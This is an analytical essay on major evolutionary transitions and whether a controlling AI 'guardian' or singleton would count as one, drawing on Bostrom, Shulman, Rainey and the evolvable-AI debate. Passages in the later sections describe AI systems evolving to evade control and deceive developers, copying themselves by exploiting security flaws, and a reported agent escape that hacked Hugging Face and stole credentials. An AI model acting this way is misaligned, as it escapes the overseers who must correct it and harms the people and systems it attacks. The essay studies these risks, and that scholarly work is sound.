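# Major evolutionary transitions as precedents for a guardian that suppresses competition

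## What a major evolutionary transition is

A major evolutionary transition is a change in which units that once reproduced on their own come to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. Genes that once copied themselves separately now travel from parent to offspring in chromosomes. Single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some solitary insects gave rise to colonies in which most members never breed. Biologists use the idea to explain why living things are nested inside one another (genes in cells, cells in bodies, bodies in colonies), and they ask at every level how the parts came to work for the whole.

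Natural selection acts on the parts of a whole as well as on the whole itself. A line of cells that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more copies of itself, at least for a time, even if this harms the body. A honeybee worker can lay eggs of her own, which hatch into males, and leave her sisters to feed them. A part is called a cheater if it takes the benefits of the whole while contributing less, or reproduces at the whole's expense. If cheaters leave more descendants than cooperating parts, they should spread until the whole falls apart. Yet most bodies hold together for a lifetime, and ant and bee colonies last through many generations of workers. Something must limit what a part can gain by outcompeting its neighbours, and much of the theory is about what sets that limit.

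People face a version of the same problem. States limit violence and theft among their citizens, but no authority of comparable power does this among states. Some writers have imagined a single agency, perhaps a very capable AI, that would. Whether creating such an agency would be a further step of the kind that produced bodies and colonies depends on what those steps consisted of.

### The list and its revisions

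The biologist Leo Buss shaped much of the current thinking on the problem with *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), which treated each new kind of individual as a collective of entities that had once reproduced independently. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight transitions. In the first three, replicating molecules came to share a compartment, separate genes joined into chromosomes, and DNA and proteins divided their work, with DNA storing information and proteins doing most of the chemistry. The fourth produced the eukaryotic cell, the large cell with a nucleus that animals, plants and fungi have. The last four produced sex, multicellular bodies, colonies with non-breeding castes, and human societies with language.

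Maynard Smith and Szathmáry grouped these events mainly because they changed how organisms store and transmit information. They also noted that in many of the eight, entities that could replicate independently before the transition could replicate only as parts of a larger unit after it. The two criteria pick out different events. Language, for example, changed how information passes between generations but did not fuse people into a new kind of organism. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts critics' complaint that a list with such an entry lacked theoretical unity. David Queller, an American evolutionary biologist, joked that the theory was really two books, "The Acquisition of Inheritance Characteristics" and "Cooperators since Life Began".

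Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, accepted the description but kept both books because neither dimension alone covered all the main achievements of evolution. His revised list has seven entries. It no longer has a separate entry for sex, and it adds one for plastids, the photosynthetic compartments of plant cells, because they descend from free-living bacteria that another cell engulfed. Many other biologists have kept only the second book, under the name "evolutionary transitions in individuality". Using that narrower reading, *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* lists four uncontroversial cases: the first protocell (a simple forerunner of the cell), the eukaryotic cell, multicellularity, and eusociality, which is colony life with a division between breeders and helpers. The narrower reading is the relevant one for a guardian because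 it concerns competition among parts.

### Two conditions

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) gives the most usable definition of the narrower reading, with two conditions. The first is mutual dependence, meaning that the parts can no longer reproduce outside the whole. Mitochondria, the energy-producing compartments of the eukaryotic cell, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer reproduce without the rest of the cell, and a queen of the higher termites cannot reproduce without her workers. The second condition is that there is so little conflict within the whole that it can be treated as a single individual, whose traits serve its own reproduction.

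Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, defines conflict as a difference between parties in what would best serve their inclusive fitness, meaning their own reproduction plus their effect on the reproduction of relatives. Conflict in this sense does not require fighting. Bourke calls it potential as long as the interests merely differ and actual once it is physically expressed. A potential conflict may never become actual, for instance because the parties lack the information to act on it.

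A group can meet either condition without the other, as the verdicts of West and colleagues on particular cases show.

| Group | Mutual dependence? | Negligible conflict? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal | Yes | Yes | The cells form a clone and cannot found a new animal alone, apart from the germ line |
| Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants, higher termites | Yes | Yes | Queens and workers need each other; conflict over reproduction is small |
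| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No | Between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, which wastes labour |
| Social aphids | No | Yes | Queens can still breed without workers or soldiers |
| Dictyostelid slime moulds | No | No | Cells can live singly for many generations, and cheaters arise when they do gather |
| Legumes and their root bacteria | No | No | The plants grow and reproduce without the bacteria, and cheating strains arise |

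West and colleagues also judge that humans meet neither criterion. However, Szathmáry keeps language-using societies on his list of transitions, and Stewart's *Towards a general theory of the major cooperative evolutionary transitions* (2020) counts complex modern societies as a transition.

Mutual dependence must be defined relative to a particular group, or it would hold of everything. A male lion depends on a lioness to breed, on zebras for food and on grass to feed the zebras, but this does not make the savannah an organism. The test is whether the lion's cells could reproduce if they were separated from one another. The dependence need not be permanent, since some parasites have lost their mitochondria in the course of evolution.

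Conflict can also be partial. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, a colony acts as one unit when foraging or disposing of refuse, but the queen and workers conflict over how many males and females to raise. West and colleagues therefore prefer to ask what increases dependence or lowers conflict, rather than whether a given species has "made" the transition. In *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Wilmsen and Kost (2026) also find many intermediate forms, and nobody knows whether these could ever complete the transition. They distinguish two properties that usually occur together: a working, self-maintaining physiology, and the capacity to take part in natural selection by leaving offspring that inherit the parent's traits. A mule has the first but not the second. In their account, a completed transition moves fitness up a level, so that selection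 acts on the whole and no longer on its parts individually.

A major transition takes at least two steps. First a cooperative group forms, and then it becomes an integrated unit whose members divide labour, communicate and depend on one another. Bourke adds a stage between these, in which the group has to stay stable. The order matters when explaining why groups first formed. Specialised tissues are a great advantage of having a body, but cells of one species probably did not specialise until after they had begun to live in clumps, so specialisation cannot explain why the first clumps formed. They could have formed because clumping protected cells against predators or let them use the substances they release more efficiently.

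### Transitions among kin and among strangers

Queller also divided the transitions into two types, which have become standard. In a fraternal transition, units of the same kind, usually relatives, join or fail to separate. The main examples are multicellularity, in which daughter cells stay together after division, and eusociality, in which grown offspring stay in the nest. The units first benefit from greater numbers, and division of labour comes later. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated units of different kinds join. They are specialised from the start, each with an ability the other lacks, as when the ancestor of the mitochondrion began living inside another cell.

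Fraternal and egalitarian transitions can fail at different points. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, writes that a fraternal transition requires a life cycle through which the collective can reproduce, while an egalitarian one requires partners with separate lines of descent to acquire a joint heredity. According to Szathmáry, kinship is the main remedy for conflict in fraternal transitions, and fairness in reproduction is the main remedy in egalitarian ones.

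Fairness in this sense often comes from how a partner reaches the next generation. Some bacteria live inside an insect and pass only from mother to young. If all of them belong to one clone, they can multiply in the long run only by helping their host have more offspring. The *Buchnera* bacteria of aphids come close to this. Root bacteria reach each new plant from outside, so a strain that takes resources from its host and gives little in return can still do well. Legumes counter this by sending more resources to the more cooperative bacteria, but West and colleagues doubt that such sanctions can suppress competition enough to carry a partnership through a transition.

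### Hamilton's rule

For fraternal transitions the basic tool is a rule that the British biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. It states when selection favours an act that costs the actor offspring and gives offspring to someone else:

rB − C > 0

C is the number of offspring the actor gives up, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which is the probability, above the population average, that the two share a gene. Relatedness is 1 between members of a clone, 1/2 between full siblings and 1/4 between half-siblings. When the actor can raise either siblings or its own young, the rule is clearer with a separate relatedness for each. Selection then favors raising siblings when B × r(siblings) exceeds C × r(offspring).

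Suppose a young female insect can either leave the nest and raise two offspring, or stay and help her mother raise three more than the mother could raise alone. In her species both sexes have two parents, so her relatedness is 1/2 both to her own offspring and to full siblings. Leaving is worth 2 × 1/2 = 1 and staying is worth 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so a gene for staying spreads. If the mother has taken a new mate, however, the extra young are half-siblings, staying is worth only 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, and a gene for leaving does better.

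A larger benefit could make staying the better choice in the second case. With five extra half-siblings, for example, the figure rises to 1.25. But the conflict remains. One offspring of her own still counts as much to the helper as two half-siblings, so she gains by slipping an egg into the nest whenever the colony loses fewer than two half-siblings as a result. Full siblings and offspring each count for 1/2, so a helper raising full siblings gains nothing by replacing one with her own offspring, and she does best when the colony produces the most young in total. This is why West and colleagues hold that a larger benefit cannot make up for lower relatedness in a major transition, even though it can in Hamilton's rule.

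The within-species transitions fit this reasoning. Obligate multicellularity arose only where bodies grew from a single cell, and obligate eusociality only where offspring stayed with a mother who had one mate for life or reproduced asexually. The stage at which a new body or colony starts from one cell or one mated queen is called a bottleneck, and it makes the parts close kin. Researchers dispute how much kinship contributed by itself and how much was added by policing, which is any action or mechanism that reduces what a part can gain at the expense of the others.

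### Selection within wholes and between them

A second way to do the accounting tracks groups instead of family trees. Suppose there are two groups of 100. Group A has 80 cooperators and 20 cheaters, and group B has 20 cooperators and 80 cheaters. Everyone in a group shares equally in what its cooperators produce, so each cheater has 0.4 offspring plus 2 times the fraction of cooperators in its group. Each cooperator has 0.2 fewer than a cheater in the same group, because only cooperators contribute.

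| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and cheaters at the start | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 | 100 and 100 |
| Offspring per cooperator and per cheater | 1.8 and 2.0 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.56 and 1.04 on average |
| Cooperators and cheaters afterwards | 144 and 40 | 12 and 64 | 156 and 104 |
| Cooperators' share, before and after | 80%, then 78.3% | 20%, then 15.8% | 50%, then 60% |

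The proportion of cooperators falls within both group A and group B, yet it rises by ten percentage points in the total population. This happens because most cooperators live in A, which grows from 100 to 184, while B shrinks from 100 to 76.

The two forces can be separated exactly. If the shares inside each group had stayed at 80 and 20 per cent, the growth of A and the decline of B would have raised cooperators to 62.5 per cent of the total. The cheaters' gains inside the groups reduce that figure by 2.5 points. The rise measures selection between wholes, the reduction measures selection within them, and the outcome depends on which is larger.

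Selection between groups can act only if the groups differ. If both had begun with 50 cooperators and 50 cheaters, each cooperator would have left 1.2 offspring and each cheater 1.4, and the cooperators' share would have dropped to 46.2 per cent. The difference between the groups also connects this example to Hamilton's rule. The average cooperator lives in a group that is 68 per cent cooperators, and the average cheater in one that is 32 per cent cooperators. That gap of 0.36 serves as relatedness in the rule. Multiplying it by the benefit of 2 gives 0.72, which is more than the cost of 0.2.

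In these terms, a major transition is the extreme case in which selection within the whole falls almost to nothing, because the parts are clones or because some mechanism prevents them from benefiting by cheating. Selection then acts almost entirely between wholes.

### Singletons and guardians

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. No singleton exists today, but a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one. Bostrom describes a machine that stays almost undetectable and only enforces certain background conditions, such as security, while the agents beneath it pursue their own ends. A guardian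 is a singleton of roughly this sort, usually imagined as an advanced AI, that lastingly prevents harmful competition among the actors beneath it.

There are three positions on how the biology applies to a guardian. The first is that a guardian would be the next major transition, since it would suppress competition among people and states much as kinship and policing suppress it among cells and bees. The second is that it would not be a transition, because a civilisation under a guardian would not reproduce as a whole. Rainey concludes the same about central AI systems that do not replicate. The third is that many enforcers would serve civilisation better than one, because they could correct each other's failures.

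## The case for a guardian as the next transition

There are two main arguments that a guardian would be the next major transition. The first is that cooperation has spread over larger and larger units, so a unit that covers the planet should come next. The second is that unrestrained competition may eventually remove the things people value, and that only an authority without rivals could prevent this. The same authors often use both, but the second argument doesn't depend on the historical trend, so it could hold even if the extrapolation fails.

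### The trend towards larger wholes

John Stewart, an Australian writer on evolution, presented the extrapolation most systematically in *Evolution's Arrow* (2000) and developed the theory in a later paper on cooperative transitions. He starts from the cheater problem, which he says a manager solves. The manager is a powerful party that can reward contributors, punish or exclude cheaters, and keep some of the extra output for itself. Because it lives on what the group produces, it has a reason to make the group productive.

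Stewart finds managers at every level, from the genetic material that manages the chemistry of a cell to the governments that manage human societies through laws and taxes. Each managed group can then cooperate with other groups or cheat them, so the same problem recurs at a larger scale. States now face this problem, and Stewart expects the series to end in a cooperative organisation that covers the whole planet. He does not expect selection to produce it unaided, so people who understand the direction of evolution would have to build it deliberately.

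The journalist Robert Wright made the case for the human part of the trend in *Nonzero* (1999). New technologies keep creating exchanges that can benefit both sides, but the gains depend on communication and trust, and Wright argues that societies have grown larger as they solved those two problems. Bostrom cites Wright when he traces social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to regional alliances and international bodies. He writes that extrapolating this trend "points to the creation of a singleton", and he thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton form, while widespread cryptography would hinder the kinds that depend on strong central control.

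The past transitions are fairly weak evidence for a next step. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives a reason to discount the biological ones, although its target is the belief that evolution can be trusted to keep producing good results. Suppose that life on 99.9 per cent of planets died out before anyone evolved who could think about it. The inhabitants of the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken rise, because nobody lives on the others to record the failures. Complex cells and animal bodies may well have had to evolve for us to exist, so their appearance is little evidence of how likely such steps are. This objection applies less to the growth from bands to states, since people in bands could have noticed if it had not happened. But that leaves only the recent history of a single species, in which large empires have also broken up.

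### Competition that removes what people value

Bostrom's main argument in the 2004 paper concerns what selection and economic competition would do to any agents able to copy themselves. It does not use cells or ant colonies as precedents, so it would stand even if no major transition had ever occurred. Bostrom sees no strong reason for or against assuming that the future will go badly by default, and he asks what could be done if it did.

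Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. Both involve uploading, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. In the first scenario, uploaded people make many copies of themselves and begin to buy mental functions from specialised modules, first arithmetic, then language, and eventually even decisions about their private lives. Over time, more efficient uploads outcompete those who prefer to do their own thinking. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings. Bostrom thinks a mind on silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons, so he does not object to machines replacing biological humans as such. He would consider this outcome a catastrophe because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth.

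In the second scenario, consciousness survives but the enjoyable parts of life disappear. Humour, love, games, art and friendship were adaptive for our ancestors, or at least accompanied traits that were. Perhaps endless drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" will maximise fitness in the future.

Bostrom thinks present conditions make both scenarios look more far-fetched than they are. Human preferences are poorly adapted to these conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to as many sperm banks as he could, but very few men want to. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society froze in their present state, selection would gradually favour people or cultures that wanted more children. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children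 per woman. Human reproduction is also slow, which has allowed the economy to grow faster than the population and average incomes to rise.

Uploads would remove the second brake. A copy is an adult as soon as it exists, so Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less. Even at one doubling a week, a single upload would have about 4.5 quadrillion copies after a year (2 to the power of 52). No economy could keep pace, and expansion into space would not help for long. A civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light gains resources roughly in proportion to the square of the elapsed time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes that. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until frequent copying became impossible.

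Bostrom doubts that the usefulness of play and art as signals would do much to preserve them. People and animals do many useless things to advertise qualities that are hard to observe, as a peacock does with its tail. But many such displays belong to sexual selection, and uploads may not reproduce sexually. An auditor who inspects a mind directly could also certify its abilities with fewer resources than a display would take, just as lenders today look at bank statements more than at watches. And signals that use up resources need not be worth having. The Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, for example, destroyed great quantities of their own wealth in contests between chiefs.

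The argument holds even if no one dies out. Bostrom calls those who keep consciousness and a taste for such activities "eudaemonic agents". They might survive without declining in number and still be outcompeted, in the sense that they hold a shrinking share of the world's resources. He counts that as a disaster too, because their competitors would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives.

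### Why control has to reach everyone

If that is the default course, Bostrom sees only two possible remedies. The first is to stop fitness-maximising agents without these values from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly faithful, but new types don't come only from random copying errors. Agents also change when they combine modules, add abilities, learn, or pick up new ideas, and nobody can fully predict the effects. To rule out every bad outcome, a society would have to ban experiment and reorganisation, and Bostrom finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also presumably copy themselves without limit and give up leisure if that increased their numbers. Prevention would require removing them from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to do that. Laws against building particular dangerous systems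 could help, but he gives prevention only a supporting role.

The other remedy is to change the fitness function, that is, which traits lead to more copies or more resources. Laws and institutions already do this to some extent. A society could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of minds it values, so that outsourcing continued where it brought the highest returns but the valued minds were not displaced. Property-owning robots without feelings might leave conscious agents better off if they added enough to total wealth.

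Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that a free market would do this without help, even though people who care about such lives could pay for them. Powerful competitors might steal property or lobby for laws that favoured them, and much of the universe has no owner yet. Values might drift over generations. The long-term survival of eudaemonic agents is also a public good. A million people may all want it, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and so spends the money on something else.

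The argument for a singleton depends on who imposes the tax. Suppose one power taxes efficiency to protect what it values and a neighbour does not. As an invented example, say they start with equal wealth and grow at 3 and 5 per cent a year. After a century the first holds about 13 per cent of their combined wealth, and after two centuries about 2 per cent. The tax works inside the first power's borders, but selection now acts between powers and favours the one without the tax. Bostrom adds that the first power may foresee this and give up its policy long before it is overrun. The arithmetic is the same as for the cooperating and cheating groups, except that competition between groups now punishes restraint within them instead of rewarding it.

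Only an authority with no outside competitor escapes selection, because there is no higher level at which its choices could be selected against. Bostrom also considers whether a long conflict might produce such an authority. Advanced agents might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, so some eudaemonic agents could bargain for a place in the winning coalition and be safe from then on. But a coalition that enforces basic laws for everyone is already a kind of singleton, and war is a destructive and dangerous way to create one.

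Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broad enough to include a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. So the argument, if it works, shows only a need for lasting global coordination, and a single powerful AI is one of several ways to provide it. Bostrom also writes that a singleton might permit novelty and experiment, but accepts that it could raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

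The most doubtful premise is probably the size of the handicap. Selection between powers may take a very long time to matter if a society that protects leisure and consciousness grows only slightly more slowly than its rivals, and it may even favor that society if leisure and consciousness make its members better at cooperating. No uploads exist, so nobody has measured the handicap for them.

### Alexander's trap and Shulman's superorganisms

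The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularized the competition argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which names the process after a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the farms run one, each earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699, so they have a reason to copy him. Once 400 have done so, even the owners without filters earn only $600, less than when everyone filtered. Yet no owner gains by switching back, because the filter would cost him $300 and save him only $1.

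Alexander finds the same structure in arms races, politics and the Malthusian trap, and he suspects that technology will weaken the limits that have so far kept competition from consuming everything. His remedy is to put a superintelligence that shares human values in charge of the whole universe, as its gardener. The essay draws on Bostrom, so it is not independent support, but it does show how common the mechanism is. However, a regulator with authority over one lake would solve the fish farmers' problem, and people have often created such regulators. The argument for extending that authority to the universe depends on Bostrom's point that any smaller authority has competitors of its own.

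*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, applies biology to emulations, which Bostrom calls uploads. Owners could copy emulations cheaply, and the copies would then diverge as they learned different things. Shulman argues that competition would favour emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for their copy-relatives. For instance, a copy that accepts deletion when its task ends is less of a burden on its group than one that bargains or resists. This would produce superorganisms, groups of copies with little internal conflict, like the cells of a body. In Hamilton's rule, relatedness between exact copies is 1, so selection favours self-sacrifice whenever the group gains more than the individual loses.

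Shulman thinks groups this capable and well coordinated might override human values, or might make global coordination problems easier to solve. A superorganism that grew large enough could become a singleton without anyone intending it, and this route to a singleton would resemble a fraternal transition more than any other route would. The weak point in the comparison is that a copy of a selfish person may be selfish towards its own copies. Cells of one body share a reproductive interest because they share genes that natural selection has tested over a very long time. Emulations would start with human loyalties, and Shulman's superorganisms would appear only if selection, or the people choosing which emulations to copy, changed those loyalties.

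### Whether AI itself will evolve

Bostrom and Shulman wrote about minds that do not yet exist, but a more recent argument concerns AI systems roughly like today's. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI may soon become capable of Darwinian evolution in its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its use. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AI systems spread in open environments and selection acts without human direction. Based on experiments with evolving computer programs, they expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the ecosystem scenario, even from very simple systems.

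*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a notice from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains the reasoning. When control over reproduction is imperfect, selection most strongly favors traits that help to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Breeding made animals easier to control because breeders did not need cattle to be intelligent, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which also makes a system better at deceiving them. A system need not be more intelligent than people to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects. AI could also evolve much faster than organisms, because it can pass on what it has learned and design improvements instead of waiting for useful mutations.

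These authors see the next major transition as a danger because AI would replace or dominate humans. Their remedy, keeping AI reproduction under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", resembles a guardian. If a single escaped lineage is enough to start uncontrolled evolution, that control would have to extend to every developer in every country, which is close to a singleton's power over one domain.

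The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the analogy with wild evolution is wrong. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he agrees that natural selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, but denies that intelligence alone does so. In the version on Human Progress, he defines domestication as control over reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, while current AI is fully domesticated because people decide which models to build and release. Breeders produced gentle dogs by not letting aggressive ones breed, and companies likewise correct models that behave badly. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich still accept that AI systems reproducing autonomously and competing in a truly Darwinian way could gravely endanger human societies. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry notes that the distinction between the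 breeder and ecosystem scenarios is much the same as his own between domestication and blind evolution.

The dispute is mostly about how near the danger is. Boudry wrote to the journal in July 2026 that the April paper overstated the danger. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong as well, because developers can test a complex system only by its behaviour, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which models copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. They do not call this evolution, but they think it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. Because the possible losses include the collapse of society, they would regulate now rather than wait for certainty.

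Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that precaution can do harm too, and says the campaign against genetically modified Golden Rice did a great deal. He grants that developers can no longer see how their systems work inside, but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. His main argument is that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving people, because its future spread doesn't depend on fooling anyone, whereas an animal that deceives successfully leaves more descendants. This seems right about a single conversation, but less sure about development. Developers build on the versions that score well, so a trait that misleads the tests could spread through developers' selection alone, without any model escaping.

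A reader of Boudry's essay raised a harder case against him. According to the reader, a system of agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It stole credentials and kept moving its command channel across public services over a weekend, with no human intervention. The reader saw this as effectively self-preservation and replication. If the account is right, it is good evidence that people can lose control of a domesticated system, but much weaker evidence of evolution, because nothing in it shows lineages of agents competing to reproduce.

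Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings until it has measurable thresholds. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) accepts that, as in major transitions, AI systems are growing in scale and teams of agents blur what counts as a single AI. But it points out that the same changes occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so on this view they are not yet evidence of a new transition.

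The two sides are closer on policy than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and expects people to need docile AIs to hunt down any feral ones. That is policing, though he does not say that a single authority should do it. The ban would face the problem Bostrom raises about local powers. A country that enforced it strictly would give up any advantage such agents offered and still be exposed to those that other countries released.

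## The case that a guardian would not be a transition

Many evolutionary biologists think that in a major transition, competition among the parts must be suppressed and the new whole must also reproduce and evolve. *The first major transition* (2026) uses the same standard. A guardian would have no parents, offspring or rivals, so by that standard it could not complete a transition, however well it suppressed competition.

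In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for a population to evolve by natural selection. Its members must differ from one another and reproduce, their offspring must resemble them, and some of the differences must affect how many offspring each one leaves. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later called any group that meets these conditions a Darwinian population. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that honeybee colonies qualify just as individual bees do. Colonies differ, they found daughter colonies, and the daughters resemble their parent because they descend from a single queen.

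A civilisation under a guardian would be the only one of its kind, so it would have no others to differ from or outbreed. It might found settlements around other stars, each with its own copy of the guardian. If the copies were independent, they could compete, and the original would no longer be a singleton. If they were not, the settlements would be new parts of the same civilisation. A guardian is supposed to be effective because it has no rivals, but having no rivals also means it belongs to no population. In Wilmsen and Kost's scheme such a civilisation would resemble a mule, which has a working physiology but no descendants.

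This case applies to the narrower reading of "transition". On Szathmáry's wider reading, a guardian that changed how people store and transmit information might still count as one. But that would do little to support the first position, because its argument is about competition among parts, which the information criterion does not involve.

### How a whole comes to reproduce

Rainey, who studies the origin of multicellular life at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, thinks biologists have tended to skip the question of how wholes began to reproduce. Selection can act on wholes only if they already reproduce, so it cannot explain how they started. He proposes that the surroundings can at first cause wholes to reproduce, an arrangement he calls a scaffold.

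His example is a pond in which the cells use up most of the oxygen. Cells grow well only at the surface, and they can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which eventually becomes too heavy and collapses. Cells from a surviving mat then reach the empty reed and start a new mat. The mats differ, reproduce and resemble their parents, although the cells have no inherited ability to form a multicellular body. Cells that grow slowly and spend resources on the glue that holds a mat together can do better in the long run than fast-growing cells whose mats soon collapse. Selection may eventually produce cells that inherit the ability to go through the whole cycle without reeds.

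A scaffold of this kind needs many wholes, some of which die and make room for others. A civilisation that covered the planet would be a single whole, so it could not have such a scaffold. A guardian could, however, act as a scaffold for smaller groups beneath it. Rainey, leaving ethics aside, imagines laws that assign people to closed groups, forbid migration between them, and split any group that reaches a set target so that its halves replace a group that failed. He doubts that the groups would keep this up on their own, and he finds it hard to see how any outside authority could keep enforcing it. A guardian would be such an authority. But then the transition would happen among the groups, and the guardian would cause it by making them compete.

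### Three ways to combine people and AI

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg raised the possibility of a transition involving AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Their opening paragraphs, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describe a worldwide AI system that works as a unit but does not replicate, and that might emerge through economic competition as well as by design. As people and AI came to depend on each other, selection might start to act on the two together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs Rainey and Hochberg see, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and a growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

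In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey considers how selection could act on a combination that includes something that never replicates. "Autogenic" means that a lineage produces the new component itself, as people have produced AI, instead of joining with an outsider. He compares three arrangements but does not predict that any of them will lead to a transition, as the Max Planck Society notes in *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

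Under persistent AI, a powerful AI coordinates or regulates human affairs without reproducing, which Rainey calls "persistence without descent". The system still improves, because its developers retrain it and each version keeps what the last one learned, but the versions form a single line that does not branch. It changes which people leave more children by affecting how they communicate and make decisions. But only people reproduce, so selection would alter human beings over the generations without producing a population of human-AI wholes. A guardian fits this arrangement better than either of the other two.

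Rainey allows one boundary case, in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with particular AI systems. Each person's reproductive success would then depend on that link, and selection could begin to act on person and system together. He says this would be "edging toward" a transition but, without reproduction of the combination itself, would remain largely outside full individuality. This case also seems to need more than one AI system. If people paired with system A had more children than people paired with system B, A's share of the population would grow. With one guardian for everybody, selection could favour only the people who did best under its rules. If the guardian lasted a thousand years, selection would have forty generations of 25 years in which to do this.

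In one scenario, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve, and some of their lineages form partnerships with people. This would resemble the union that produced the eukaryotic cell. Rainey expects conflicts of interest, which the partners would have to contain by policing, sanctions or choosing whom to work with. A partnership is far from certain, since the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AI systems that replicate efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. If AI systems replaced humanity, that would not be a transition in Rainey's sense, because no joint individual would exist. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, still classes the evolution of AI as domesticated, which would mean that this scenario has not begun.

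**Inherited AI.** In the remaining arrangement, children receive AI systems that carry over what their parents' systems have learned. This wouldn't require changing human genes. A law requiring parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's devices would be enough. Families already do something similar when they hand down phones with the apps still on them. Each person and their device would then form a pair, with a parent pair and, in time, offspring pairs. Some pairs would leave more descendants than others, and selection could make the two partners increasingly dependent on each other. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

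One objection is that people have passed tools to their children for a very long time without becoming one organism with the tools. Rainey accepts the similarity but answers that a hammer hardly learns from its owner, while an AI can respond at once and change what the owner does next. Inheriting the AI from one parent would probably work best, as it does with mitochondria, because versions from two parents could conflict within the child. The arrangement's weak point is control of the copying, because a government or religious group could insert instructions that served its own interests, and every later generation would inherit them.

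Companies might follow a similar path. They vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines and accumulated knowledge were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy that system to a new site and recruit new staff, so the new company would resemble the old one. Market competition would then favour the companies that left the most successful copies. Rainey expects that these companies would hire and keep people to the extent that those people complied with the system. A guardian that restrained competition among such companies could prevent a transition, because it would weaken the selection that might turn them into individuals.

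### What the parts lose

If people and a guardian did somehow become one evolutionary individual, Rainey's account of the earlier transitions suggests this would be a reason for worry. He writes that in every known case the parts progressively lost their autonomy, as genes did in chromosomes and cells did in animals. Leaving is difficult because, according to Wilmsen and Kost, a unit that depends on others for an essential function typically loses the ability to exist without them. They include defence against predators and parasites among such functions, so protection, the main thing a guardian would offer, can create this dependence by itself.

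The eukaryotic cell also shows that partners can fare very differently. It began as an association between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The archaeon's descendants became the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which has lost most of its genome and works under the control of the nucleus. Rainey concludes that evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the lineage that starts a union will control it. People made AI, but selection on the combination of people and AI would favour whichever partner coordinated it better, and people could end up in the position of the mitochondria.

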